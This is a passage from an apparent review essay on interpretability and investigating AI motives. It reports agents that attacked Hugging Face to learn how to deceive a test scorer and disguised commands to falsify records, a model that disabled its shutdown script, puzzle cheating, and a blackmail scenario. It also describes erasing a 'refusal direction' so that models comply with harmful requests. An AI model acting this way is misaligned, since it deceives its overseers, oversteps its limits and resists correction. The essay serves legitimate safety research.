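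Investigators faced a much larger case in July 2026, when about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test that required each to break into a piece of software and retrieve a string of data, the flag, as proof. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scorer worked, although stealing the answers would have been the more obvious motive. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

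The agents could already produce the flag for any task when they went to Hugging Face, which supports this conclusion. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks, and some found a way to communicate through a shared message board. Within hours they had worked out how the test generated its flags. But they believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had not obtained its flag by the intended route, so they went to Hugging Face to look for clues about how to deceive it. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI had not implemented this check, and the flags would have worked.

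This is a contrastive explanation. The wish to pass explains why the agents cheated, but it takes their false belief about the scorer to explain why they attacked another company when they could have submitted the flags they had.

The evidence came mostly from what the agents wrote. Wijk and colleagues had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts with the raw chain of thought. They worked at OpenAI for six days and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. The attackers had also been trying to falsify their own records. In roughly 7 percent of the evaluated transcripts, an agent disguised a command as a different one at least once, though always on a small scale.

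A counterfactual test would strengthen the explanation. Researchers could repeat the setup safely, tell the agents truthfully that the scorer checks only the flag, and see whether they still look for information outside the test. If they submitted their flags without looking further, the false belief would have been necessary for the attack.

The agents joined the attack only to pass a test, but that motive does not make it a mistake. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents recognized the attack as outside the scope of their tasks and joined anyway, which counts toward misalignment under the definition used in model forensics.

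### What the method depends on

The basic difficulty with model forensics is that many motives can produce the same behavior, including motives that a person would never think of. Its supporters reply that motives which produce the same behavior in one situation will produce different behavior in another, so an investigator should keep varying the situation. They define a motive as a simple factor that helps explain a model's behavior across many contexts. They also think that a weaker investigator can learn a lot about a stronger model this way, though not about a superintelligent one.

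This reply works best for a model that isn't trying to mislead anyone. A capable and misaligned model would probably misbehave when it has an innocent excuse, and it might behave well whenever it recognizes an experiment. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* therefore recommends realistic settings that the model does not recognize as tests. These will be harder to build as models get better at recognizing tests.

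Another concern is that forensics relies on the chain of thought, which may have little to do with the answer. In pilot experiments, *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter* (2026) measured how much a model's answers depended on its written reasoning. The measure was close to zero on many question-answering items, meaning the answer was almost independent of the reasoning, but it rose as high as 0.56 on some logic problems.

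Supporters of forensics accept that the chain of thought can be unfaithful. They use it to suggest hypotheses, which they then test by experiment, so a hypothesis based on a misleading remark should fail. But an investigator can reject a wrong reason and still never think of the right one. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* makes this point with an imaginary monitor that perfectly answers any yes-or-no question about a model, but only if someone thinks of the question. In the case of the made-up search results, few people would have thought to ask whether the model believed it was under attack.

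If future models reason in a form nobody can read, investigators will need another source of hypotheses, and an unsupervised search for features could be most valuable then. So far, researchers have had readable text to compare it with. Anthropic found that AI agents with tools for reading activations predicted the effects of prompt edits no better than agents that only read the transcript. This result counts against using those tools now, but it doesn't show how they would compare if the transcript contained no reasoning.

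Investigators also have to be able to reproduce an incident, which is possible only if the company saved the full message history and a copy of the files as they were. Even then, the agent may have used a live website that has since changed. A language model could simulate the website's responses, but the simulation might leave out whatever provoked the action. The Hugging Face attack would be especially hard to reproduce because about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on the board for days.

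Cost limits the method too. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI provided free. Few incidents will justify spending that much, and even an ordinary investigation takes a lot of labor. Companies could afford to investigate only the most suspicious cases, and only if their monitoring systems raised few false alarms.

### Tasks or curiosity

The DeepMind team's announcement also started an argument about how science makes progress. One commenter, a researcher, objected to choosing projects by expected impact, comparative advantage, or whether they will produce useful results within ten years. The commenter argued that this steers people away from important discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed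 them. The commenter also complained that large parts of AI safety research had stopped even trying to find a full solution, a criticism aimed more at other work than at the team's.

Others disagreed. One replied that nearly all progress comes from incremental work. Another pointed out that curiosity had also driven the AI research that created the danger. A longtime skeptic of mechanistic interpretability thought the field should have seen the outcome coming, and partly blamed the field's admiration for Olah.

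In an appendix, the team anticipated the main objection and conceded that the most important insights may come from undirected work. Its members disagreed about how much of this work to do, but agreed that part of the field should do it. However, the team expected curiosity-driven work to be overrepresented because many researchers enjoy it most, so an additional researcher would probably do more good on a practical problem.

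The DeepMind team's own rules let researchers follow their curiosity for a fixed period, often two weeks, before looking for a task that shows whether they have found anything real. If they have not, they can extend the period once. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which the DeepMind team admires, is looser. It starts with an interesting question or behavior, tries whatever seems promising, and uses objective tasks mainly as a check at the end.

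The evidence so far partly supports both sides. A strict two-week limit would have made it harder to develop the cross-layer transcoders that researchers used to discover how a model plans a rhyme. The DeepMind team itself counts that discovery as a success and says some kinds of research need more than two weeks. But the team learned how useful its own dictionaries were only by trying them on tasks.

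The disagreement is mostly about what share of researchers should take each approach, and nobody has counted how many take each one now. The team has the impression that most of the field still favors curiosity-driven science, but finds it hard to tell whether too many people are pursuing complete reverse-engineering.

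## The view that neither features nor decisions are the right target

Researchers who start with features and those who start with decisions both assume that they can explain their chosen target. Some critics object that features leave out the mechanisms that use them. Others argue that a model may have no single reason for an action, or that large networks are too complex for either kind of explanation.

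### The machinery that uses the features

The two toy agents in the first section had the same features but different rules for combining them. In a real network, those rules are in the weights. A researcher could describe every activation correctly and still not know how the network produced it or what the next layer will do with it. Lee Sharkey made this point to Daniel Filan in episode 41 of the podcast AXRP, contrasting the study of computations with the study of their results.

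Sharkey's alternative is parameter decomposition, which splits up a network's weights instead of its activations. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. They treat all the weights as one long vector and look for a set of components, each a vector of the same length, that meets three criteria:

- **Faithfulness:** the components add up to the network's original weights.
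- **Minimality:** on any one input, as few components as possible are enough to reproduce what the network does.
- **Simplicity:** each component uses as little computational machinery as possible, which they measure by the ranks of its matrices.

The simplest kind of matrix has rank one. It reads how far an activation points along one direction, $v$, and writes that much of another direction, $u$. In a constructed example, a weight matrix $W$ is the sum of two such components:

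$$W x = (v_1 \cdot x)\,u_1 + (v_2 \cdot x)\,u_2$$

Suppose $v_1$ detects mentions of France and $u_1$ pushes the model toward "Paris", while $v_2$ detects mentions of Japan and $u_2$ pushes toward "Tokyo". In a sentence about France, $v_2 \cdot x$ is zero, so deleting the second component changes nothing.

Each criterion rules out a trivial solution that the other two would allow. Leaving $W$ whole is faithful and uses only one component per input, but that component isn't simple. Splitting $W$ into individual weights is faithful and simple, but most inputs would require most of the weights. Without the faithfulness criterion, a researcher could invent simple components unrelated to the network.

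Braun and colleagues tested the method on three toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew. One stored more features than it had dimensions, one computed more functions than it had neurons, and one spread each function over several layers. The method recovered the mechanisms in all three with only small errors. What counts as recovery is less clear for a network that nobody understands in advance. Sharkey told Filan that he was undecided whether such a network has one true decomposition or whether researchers simply prefer the shortest explanation.

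The original method required too much compute for real language models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the compute needed, and in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues decomposed a small but complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They allowed for 38,912 rank-one components, but the method used only about 10,000, with an average of 205 at each token.

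Bushnaq and colleagues also added a fourth criterion, because a decomposition can reproduce a network's outputs without describing the network. For example, it could be a lookup table, with a separate component that gives the right answer for each training example and all the other components declared unnecessary on that example. To rule this out, they require that the output stay about the same when any combination of the "unnecessary" components is switched back on, fully or partly. During training, an optimizer searches for the combinations that change the output most.

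One benefit is that the number of components in use depends little on the limit the researcher sets. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied this limit eightfold, the number stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. The number of transcoder features, by contrast, grew roughly in line with dictionary size. This is the feature splitting that makes dictionaries hard to interpret.

The components can also help to explain why the model chose one closing symbol over another. After an opening angle bracket and some mathematical symbols, the model gave a closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing two components cut this to 0.046, and the model shifted toward other closing symbols, such as a round bracket.

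The decomposition is still far from exact. With only the components the method marks as necessary, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after a tenth of its training. A long enough search also finds combinations of supposedly unnecessary components whose removal ruins the output. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs show which components influenced which, but not the function that connects them. Critics of features said this same function was missing.

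Researchers disagree about how well the method scales. In a post narrated by LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), its developers call parameter decomposition "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) got much worse results in *Weights Read and Write Features* when they applied the 2026 method to one weight matrix from Gemma 2 2B and one from Qwen3-8B. They gave a language model four passages that activated one component and a fifth that activated another, and asked it to find the odd one out. It was right 20 and 22 percent of the time, when guessing would give 20 percent. For their own method, the figures were 62 and 57 percent. These results aren't conclusive, because they were testing a competitor's method on single matrices, but nobody has yet shown the 2026 method working on a large model.

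The critics are right that a list of features is incomplete, but the method that Cao and colleagues propose suggests that an account of the weights needs features too. The method learns features and weight components together, and each feature determines when its matching component is switched on. They applied it to all 72 weight matrices they studied in GPT-2 small and looked again at how the model chooses Mary over John. They found a component that responds to repeated names and traced its output to the attention head that steers the model away from John. To describe this component, they had to say what information it reads and writes, which is what features describe.

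### One action, several processes

Model forensics aims to determine whether a model knew it was acting against the user's intent. This assumes that the model has one view of what it is doing. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports an objection from Jack Lindsey of Anthropic that a model may be "split-brained". The model may represent a belief at one token position but not at another, or one circuit may drive an action while another represents disapproval of it.

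Suppose an agent deletes a file, and researchers find that its activations represented the deletion as wrong. They then change that representation, and the agent deletes the file just as often. The information was present in the model, but the circuit that chose the action didn't use it, so it is unclear whether the agent knew it was doing something wrong. The forensic definition of misalignment depends on what the model knew, and therefore gives no clear answer here.

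Lindsey also questions what an action reveals about the assistant, the character that a chat model plays. Things outside the character's view of the situation may influence the underlying language model. So if Claude blackmails someone in a test, it doesn't follow that the character is unethical in general.

Supporters of forensics reply that a motive, as they define it, is only a simple factor that helps explain behavior across contexts. This resembles the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which we predict what a system will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. On this view, researchers don't need to find one place in the network where the motive is stored. For example, the post reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheated at puzzles and prompting rarely stopped it, but it cheated far less against a person. Knowing whether the opponent is a person helps predict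 cheating even if several circuits are involved.

This is a good reply if the goal is to predict what the model will do next, but it helps less in explaining a single action. The post concedes that when a model makes poor work look successful, it may be impossible, or even meaningless, to say from one transcript whether the model was misaligned or just not capable enough. It suggests checking whether the behavior becomes more common as tasks get harder or oversight gets weaker. That would reveal a pattern, but two actions that fit the same pattern could still have different causes.

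The definition also doesn't guarantee that a motive exists. If no simple factor predicts the behavior across contexts, the model may have no stable motive of that kind. Lindsey's objection would then be correct for that behavior, and the investigator would have learned this by experiment.

### How much evidence a claim about intent needs

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) want researchers to meet a higher standard before they use words such as "deception" or "self-preservation". Their position paper, *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, distinguishes three levels of evidence. The last column of the table applies them to the model that disabled its shutdown script.

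| Evidence | What it can support | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioral | The model does something at a certain rate in a stated setting | It disables the script in some share of runs |
| Functional | The behavior reliably has a harmful effect | Operators repeatedly fail to stop it, across different prompts and setups |
| Causal-mechanistic | A particular factor causes the behavior | Stating which instruction takes priority ends the resistance |

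Gupta and colleagues regard claims about intent as unsupported without the third kind of evidence, causal-mechanistic evidence. Despite its name, this evidence can come from outside the model. The cause can be a prompt condition or a training signal, and behavior that keeps serving the same objective when the incentives change also counts. Supporters of forensics could therefore meet this standard with good behavioral experiments, but those experiments still wouldn't show whether another circuit represented disapproval.

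Their experiments show why they want a higher standard. When they scored the same set of answers with different judge models and cutoffs, the share that counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 percent. They also found that probes other researchers had trained to detect deception often flagged harmless sarcasm and lines that the model was only translating or reciting, so a positive reading was weak evidence that the model intended to deceive.

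One objection is that waiting for better evidence could be dangerous. Companies and governments have used calls for more research to delay action on tobacco and fossil fuels. Gupta and colleagues answer that behavioral evidence is already enough to justify monitoring a model and investigating further. Their standard applies to what researchers claim to have shown, so a company can take precautions before anyone has shown intent.

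### Too complex to explain

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, doubts that mechanistic explanations of large models are feasible. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) compare language models to the weather and the brain. Meteorologists don't track individual molecules, and few psychologists explain behavior neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that the organization of a complex system's parts matters more than any part in isolation, so researchers should look for regularities at a higher level.

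They apply this to decisions as well. A driver who chose one parking spot over the one next to it often can't say why, because many small influences contributed and none stands out. If a model's choices are like this, a contrastive question may have no short answer.

Hendrycks and Hiscott's best argument is about compression. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, the model could probably have been much smaller. A shorter description also has to leave something out, and they expect it to leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

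This is a convincing argument against a short explanation of everything a model does, but someone investigating one action doesn't need one. In the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, specifying which 205 of the roughly 10,000 components are in use at one token takes only about 180 bytes. This shows that describing one step can take far less space than describing the whole network. The example doesn't refute Hendrycks and Hiscott, since a list of components is useless to anyone who doesn't know what they do, and those 205 alone reproduce the model poorly.

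Rare cases are harder to dismiss. Bushnaq and colleagues accept that their short descriptions are only mostly faithful, and think this is usually worth it because the descriptions still predict nearly all the cases they care about. The exceptions they have in mind come from removing unusual combinations of components. Hendrycks and Hiscott worry about unusual inputs, because a description that works on ordinary text may fail on the prompt that leads an agent to do something dangerous.

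Researchers can test whether a decision resembles the choice of a parking spot. Gemini's resistance to shutdown disappeared when they clarified one instruction, so that choice had a short explanation even though the model is enormous. Kimi's email to investors was more like choosing a parking spot, since several considerations contributed to it.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months tracing how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, did one task, and their explanation held up less well when the task's format changed slightly. Attribution graphs are much faster, but they leave most prompts without a satisfying explanation.

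The usual answer to this record is that partial understanding has already been useful. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Arditi and colleagues, who found a direction that controls refusal in several open models. Removing it stopped the models from refusing harmful requests and left their general abilities almost unchanged. The study succeeded by starting with a behavior and finding one direction for it, which is close to the representation engineering that Hendrycks helped to develop and recommends. It therefore gives little support to the bottom-up program, though it does support the value of partial understanding.

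Parameter decomposition has produced a more direct test. Bushnaq and colleagues found a component that was active at the start of emoticons and edited it so that the model would complete them as surprised faces. The edit worked, which means they had understood something about how the model completes emoticons. But ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects, and the researchers had picked the task because it looked easy.

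## Whether a decision can be located inside a model

One argument for studying features first is that a decision may have no particular location in a model. Many components in many layers may each contribute a little to it. The information behind it may also be spread across many token positions. And when a model reasons in writing before it acts, part of the decision is in the text it writes and then reads back, so no single pass through the layers contains all of it. A decision can be spread out in one of these ways and compact in another.

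### Components that compensate for each other

Disabling a model's components one at a time and seeing which ones change the outcome may not reveal where the model makes a decision, because other components may compensate. Wang and colleagues found backup heads that do this in GPT-2 small. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes the same thing on a larger scale. When researchers knocked out one attention layer while a model was recalling a fact, another attention layer had more effect on the answer than usual. They asked whether the answer should be attributed to the layer that normally produces it or to the components that compensate when that layer is gone.

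Researchers can measure how much a model compensates for a removed attention head. Suppose a head normally adds 2 to the score of the right token. If removing it lowers the score by only 1.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.8. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measured this for every attention head in Pythia-1B, a small open model, on a million tokens of its training data. To study each head's usual job, Rushing and Nanda looked only at the 2 percent of tokens where the head had the largest direct effect. The model compensated imperfectly for many heads in later layers, as did other models of various sizes.

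*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) recounts that Rushing and Nanda traced part of this compensation to the way a model rescales its activations. In a constructed example, a final activation has 8 units in the "Mary" direction, 6 of them from one head, and 6 units in an unrelated direction, so its length is 10. Removing the head leaves 2 units in the "Mary" direction and reduces the length to about 6.3. When the model rescales the vector to a length of 10, the 2 becomes about 3.2. The score for Mary therefore falls by about 4.8 instead of 6, although no other component has changed what it does.

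Researchers can also use the compensation to find the backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a method of removing the main circuit and then looking for components that had little effect before but matter afterward. It concludes that a single circuit found in the undisturbed model cannot fully explain a model that repairs itself.

An explanation of why an agent deleted a file can often leave out the backup circuits, because they did little on that occasion. But anyone trying to prevent the next deletion has to account for them, because disabling the main circuit may not be enough.

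### One direction for refusing

The best-known evidence that a decision can be compact comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, in which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the activations over 128 harmful requests and over 128 harmless ones, and subtracted one average from the other. They did this at every layer and at every token between the end of the request and the start of the answer, then kept the resulting direction that best controlled refusal on other prompts.

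To erase a direction $\hat r$ (a vector of length 1) from an activation $x$, they subtracted however much of $x$ pointed along it:

$$x' = x - \hat r\,(\hat r \cdot x)$$

Erasing the direction at every layer and token position made the models comply with many harmful requests they normally refuse. Adding it at a single layer made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

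A single vector in a space of thousands of dimensions is a very compact way to control a decision, but finding one doesn't show where in the model the decision is made. Erasing the vector's direction everywhere doesn't reveal which layer first wrote it or what caused that layer to do so.

The direction also controlled some models much better than others. When Arditi and colleagues built the erasure into the weights of Llama-2 70B, it bypassed refusals on 62.9 percent of a set of harmful requests without a system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, but on 4.4 percent with the model's default one. The default prompt apparently caused refusals that did not depend on this direction. The system prompt made little difference in three Qwen models.

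It is also not certain what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues found it by comparing harmful requests, nearly all of which models refuse, with harmless ones, which they almost never refuse. It could therefore represent the judgment that a request is harmful, the choice to refuse, or a mixture. *Minionese* (2026) describes later work by Zhao and colleagues, who found a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a separate refusal direction at the tokens after it. Some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards) stopped the model from refusing even though it still represented the request as harmful. *Minionese* also cites Wollschläger and colleagues, who found families of directions that can control refusal.

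*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals over safety, missing abilities and overly vague requests. Each kind has its own direction, but steering along any of them produced much the same tradeoff between refusing what the model should refuse and refusing too much. In a sparse autoencoder, the kinds shared a core of latents, and each also had its own latents that affected the style of the refusal. So the last step, refusing or not, looks fairly compact, while the grounds for refusing, which an investigator usually wants to know, are more varied.

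### A tool call predicted before any reasoning

A more ambitious claim is that a model chooses its action before it starts to reason in writing. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, tested this on two small open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They used the When2Call and BFCL benchmarks, in which a model receives a request and a list of software tools and must decide whether to call one.

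In one study, researchers trained simple probes to predict from a single activation whether the model would end up calling a tool. The earliest activation they used comes just before the first reasoning token. They scored the probes by AUROC, which is the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case with a tool call than to a randomly chosen case without one. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. Before any reasoning, the best probes scored above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. The probes did worse about 5 percent of the way into the reasoning and were nearly perfect by the end. The early prediction matched the one at the end of the reasoning more than 80 percent of the time.

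Esakkiraja and colleagues then used steering to test whether this early signal affects the action. They took the average early activation in cases with a tool call, $\mu_{+}$, and in cases without one, $\mu_{-}$, and added a multiple of the difference while the model ran:

$$v = \mu_{+} - \mu_{-}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model toward calling a tool, and a negative $\alpha$ pushes it away. Each was tested on 100 cases where the model had originally made the opposite decision. The table shows the percentage of decisions that flipped at each of three strengths.

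| Model and benchmark | Size of $\alpha$ | Stopped calling a tool | Started calling a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 4, 8, 12 | 10, 26, 49 | 16, 38, 62 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 4, 8, 12 | 6, 12, 26 | 11, 32, 53 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 4, 8, 12 | 10, 9, 11 | 3, 13, 21 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 10, 20, 30 | 9, 27, 58 | 29, 52, 79 |

Steering with a control vector of similar size, taken from an unrelated true-or-false task, flipped none of the decisions, so the effect doesn't come merely from disturbing the model. But the results vary a lot, and even the strongest steering stopped GLM-Z1-9B from calling a tool in only 11 percent of cases on When2Call.

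In one example, a user told Qwen3-4B to "play baby Shark", but the only available tool controlled the playback volume. The probe estimated the probability of a tool call at 0.16, and without steering the model explained that it couldn't play the song. With steering, it reasoned that the user must want the volume tool, and set the volume to 100. Two other language models classified such cases. For Qwen3-4B on When2Call, they agreed on 58 decisions that steering had flipped toward a tool call, and in 53 of these the model had invented facts, settings or user wishes to justify the call. Esakkiraja and colleagues conclude that the written reasoning often rationalizes a choice that steering has imposed.

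The probe and the steering vector may both capture whether a tool fits the request rather than a decision to call it. In these benchmarks, the right action depends mostly on whether one of the tools fits, and some prompts offer no tools at all. A probe that detected a fitting tool would therefore predict the action very well even if the model had not yet chosen anything. The steering vector comes from the same two groups of prompts, so it has the same ambiguity. Adding it may have made Qwen3-4B represent the volume tool as suitable for playing a song. The strange reasoning would then reflect that mistaken representation rather than justify a choice already made.

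A probe at this point also can't read more than a tendency. Before the first reasoning token, a model's activations depend only on the prompt $x$. If the same prompt leads to a tool call in 60 runs out of 100, the activations are the same in all 100, and no probe can tell the 60 from the 40. What separates them is the chain of thought $c$ that the model happens to write:

$$P(\text{tool} \mid x) = \sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\, P(\text{tool} \mid x, c)$$

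The high AUROC therefore suggests that most prompts in these benchmarks leave little doubt about the outcome. A harder test would use prompts that contain a suitable tool and differ in how often the model calls it. Researchers could also have another model predict the outcome from the prompt's text alone and see how much better the probe does.

Finally, Esakkiraja and colleagues added the vector both while the model read the prompt and while it wrote, so the steering does not test a single site. Some of the effect may have come from the reasoning itself. When Qwen3-4B answered without reasoning first, the strongest steering flipped only 18 to 29 percent of decisions, compared with 26 to 62 percent when it reasoned. Steering only the last token of the prompt and then letting the model run freely would better test whether the choice is already present at that point.

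### Choices that form during the reasoning

Whether a model makes its choice before it starts reasoning seems to depend on how hard the question is. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on an easier multiple-choice test that mainly requires recall and a harder one on graduate-level science. Partway through the reasoning, they tried to predict the final answer with a probe, by making the model answer immediately, and by asking another language model to read the text so far.

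On the easier test, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, while the model reading the text became accurate only later. When asked what the term "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 went through all four options three times, although the probe had predicted its answer with more than 90 percent confidence since before the first step. On the harder test, all three methods started near chance and improved together. The difference between the two tests was smaller for GPT-OSS.

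Boppana and colleagues also found that the answer is spread over token positions. A probe that read the activation at a single token did little better than guessing, but one that learned how much to weight each token and combined their activations worked well. Esakkiraja and colleagues succeeded with single activations, but they chose special positions, such as the end of the prompt and the end of the reasoning, where a model probably has to gather what it needs for its next step. Their probes may have done worse early in the reasoning because the information was at other tokens, not because the model had become less decided.

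Even when a choice forms during the reasoning, it may form abruptly. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut off a model's reasoning after each sentence and made it answer, a technique that *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) had used to find reasoning written after the conclusion was inevitable. If $p_i$ is the model's confidence in its answer after sentence $i$, the commitment boundary is the sentence that raises it most:

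$$i^* = \arg\max_i\,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary came 43 to 68 percent of the way through its reasoning, depending on the test, compared with 13 to 23 percent for a Gemma 4 model. In most cases the model then kept writing, often appearing to doubt or recheck its answer, but this additional writing had almost no effect on the answer it gave.

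To check this, Scalena and colleagues changed a fifth of the numbers in the reasoning of gpt-oss-20b. The model kept its answer in 95 percent of runs when the changed numbers came after the boundary, and in 61 percent when they came before it. The comparison isn't quite fair, because when they changed the earlier numbers they also deleted everything after the boundary, so the model had no chance to detect the errors. They had also excluded questions that the model could answer correctly without reasoning, so their results don't show how often a model settles on an answer before it starts reasoning.

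Forcing a model to answer early can also make the wrong sentence look decisive. Suppose a model decides at sentence 10 to solve a problem by a certain method and does the calculation at sentence 40. If someone makes it answer at sentence 30, it gets the answer wrong, so sentence 40 looks decisive. But sentence 10 may have made sentence 40 almost certain.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, avoid this by letting the model continue. For each sentence, they run the model 100 times from just before it and 100 times from just after it, and compare the final answers. From the first group they keep only the runs in which the model wrote something with a different meaning in that sentence's place. The importance of sentence $S$ is then

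$$D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T \not\approx S)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

where $T$ is the replacement sentence, $A'$ is the final answer in those runs and $A$ is the final answer in runs that include $S$. The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart two distributions are, and it is zero if they are the same.

With forced answers, the important sentences seemed to be calculations, but with resampling they were mostly sentences in which the model made a plan or expressed doubt and went back. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first pursued the answer 20, counting four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 0110 in binary and its first zero doesn't count. Correct arithmetic within the wrong approach won't fix this kind of mistake, but a sentence that questions the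 approach might.

Scalena and colleagues found that doubts near the end of the reasoning have no effect, while Bogdan and colleagues found that doubts matter a great deal. The results are compatible, because Bogdan and colleagues studied only sentences written before the model had converged on an answer. Their main results come from 20 reasoning traces from one 14-billion-parameter model, although they also tried their methods on other reasoning models. They also measured importance by hiding each sentence from all later ones, but this measure correlated only weakly with resampling (0.20 on average).

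In one study, researchers chose math problems that the model solves between 25 and 75 percent of the time, so the prompt alone didn't determine the outcome. The outcome can then depend on whether the model happens to write a sentence like "Wait, the leading digit is different". The software picks each token partly at random, so no activation before that sentence could have contained the final choice. Researchers can still narrow the search to a few sentences out of more than a hundred, but doing so takes thousands of reruns for a single reasoning trace.

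### A small workspace

In July 2026 Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which argues that models keep a small set of directions for deliberate reasoning, separate from the much larger amount of processing that they do automatically. The researchers found these directions by asking how a small change to an activation $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ would, on average, affect the activations of the last layer, from which the model picks its words:

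$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

The average covers the current position and every later position $t'$ across 1,000 prompts. Multiplying this average by the model's output matrix gives one direction for each word in the vocabulary. A direction is active when the model is disposed to say that word, now or later, even if it never does. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, these directions carry meaningful content from a little over a third of the way through the layers until just before the end. About 25 are active at a time, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations.

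In one experiment, a model had been choosing between A and B, most recently A. The prompt told it that the result had made it happy or sad, and asked it to repeat or switch. Although the prompt mentioned both strategies, only the one that fit the result was strongly active in the workspace. Swapping the "repeat" and "switch" directions between the two prompts flipped the model's choice in both cases. This is better evidence of a choice than the tool-call probe, because a reading that only reflected the prompt's wording would have shown both strategies. The choice was very simple, though, with a single consideration and a one-letter answer.

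Other experiments show that information can be decodable from a model even when the model isn't using it for the task at hand. The researchers gave a model a passage in Spanish and replaced the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in Spanish when asked to. The word "Spanish" was equally readable in the workspace during both tasks, but the model used it only to name the author.

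They also built probes for unstated steps in a chain of reasoning, such as "China" in a question that describes the country without naming it. The workspace accounted for only 10 to 15 percent of a typical probe's direction, but swapping that part for another country's changed the answer in 61 percent of prompts. Swapping the rest changed it in 28 percent, and in only 6 percent when the workspace was held fixed. Most of a probe's direction may therefore have little to do with the model's answer.

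The researchers also tested a decision with more at stake. In a fictional scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. Its workspace contained words such as "fake" and "fictional", and when the researchers removed the directions for those words, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. Its suspicion that the scenario was a test was therefore one reason for its restraint. But the model still declined in most runs, usually on ethical grounds, so the researchers had located one reason for the decision, not the decision itself.

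### Readable at a site or made there

Researchers may be able to read a choice from an activation, and even change the model's action by editing that activation, although the model made the choice at an earlier layer or token. Similarly, altering a court clerk's record of a verdict could change what happens to the defendant, although the jury reached the verdict somewhere else.

A stricter test is to change something earlier in the computation and then restore the original activation at the suspected site. If the original action returns too, the influence ran through that site. Anthropic's researchers did something similar when they held the workspace fixed. But passing this test isn't enough to locate a decision. The last layer's activation at the final token passes automatically because it fully determines the next-token probabilities, and it would be odd to say that models make all their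 decisions in the last layer.

To say that a model made a decision at a particular site, a researcher would have to show that separate considerations go in and a choice comes out. In the toy agent that acts only if the user is in a hurry and the action can be undone, that site is where the model combines the two conditions. The attribution graphs for answering or declining a question come closer to showing this than any probe does, because in them familiar names and the default to decline feed into the same features.

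By this standard, nobody has fully located any of the decisions discussed here, but some are clearly more compact than others. When a model refuses an openly harmful request, repeats or switches a choice, or calls a tool that plainly fits, it has few alternatives and the prompt nearly determines the outcome. In these cases researchers have found one or a few directions that can often change the outcome. Answers to hard questions form during the reasoning, so an investigator has to find the important sentences before looking at any activations. Decisions with several independent reasons, such as declining to blackmail someone, may have no single location.

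An agent's decision to delete a file could belong to any of these groups. Scalena and colleagues did not test agents or tool use, and they caution that in long tasks the commitment boundary may look different or not exist. An investigator could start by rerunning the agent repeatedly from the same prompt. If it deletes the file nearly every time, how the model processed the prompt probably explains the deletion. If it deletes the file only half the time, what it wrote during the run probably matters more.

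## What could serve as the unit of a decision

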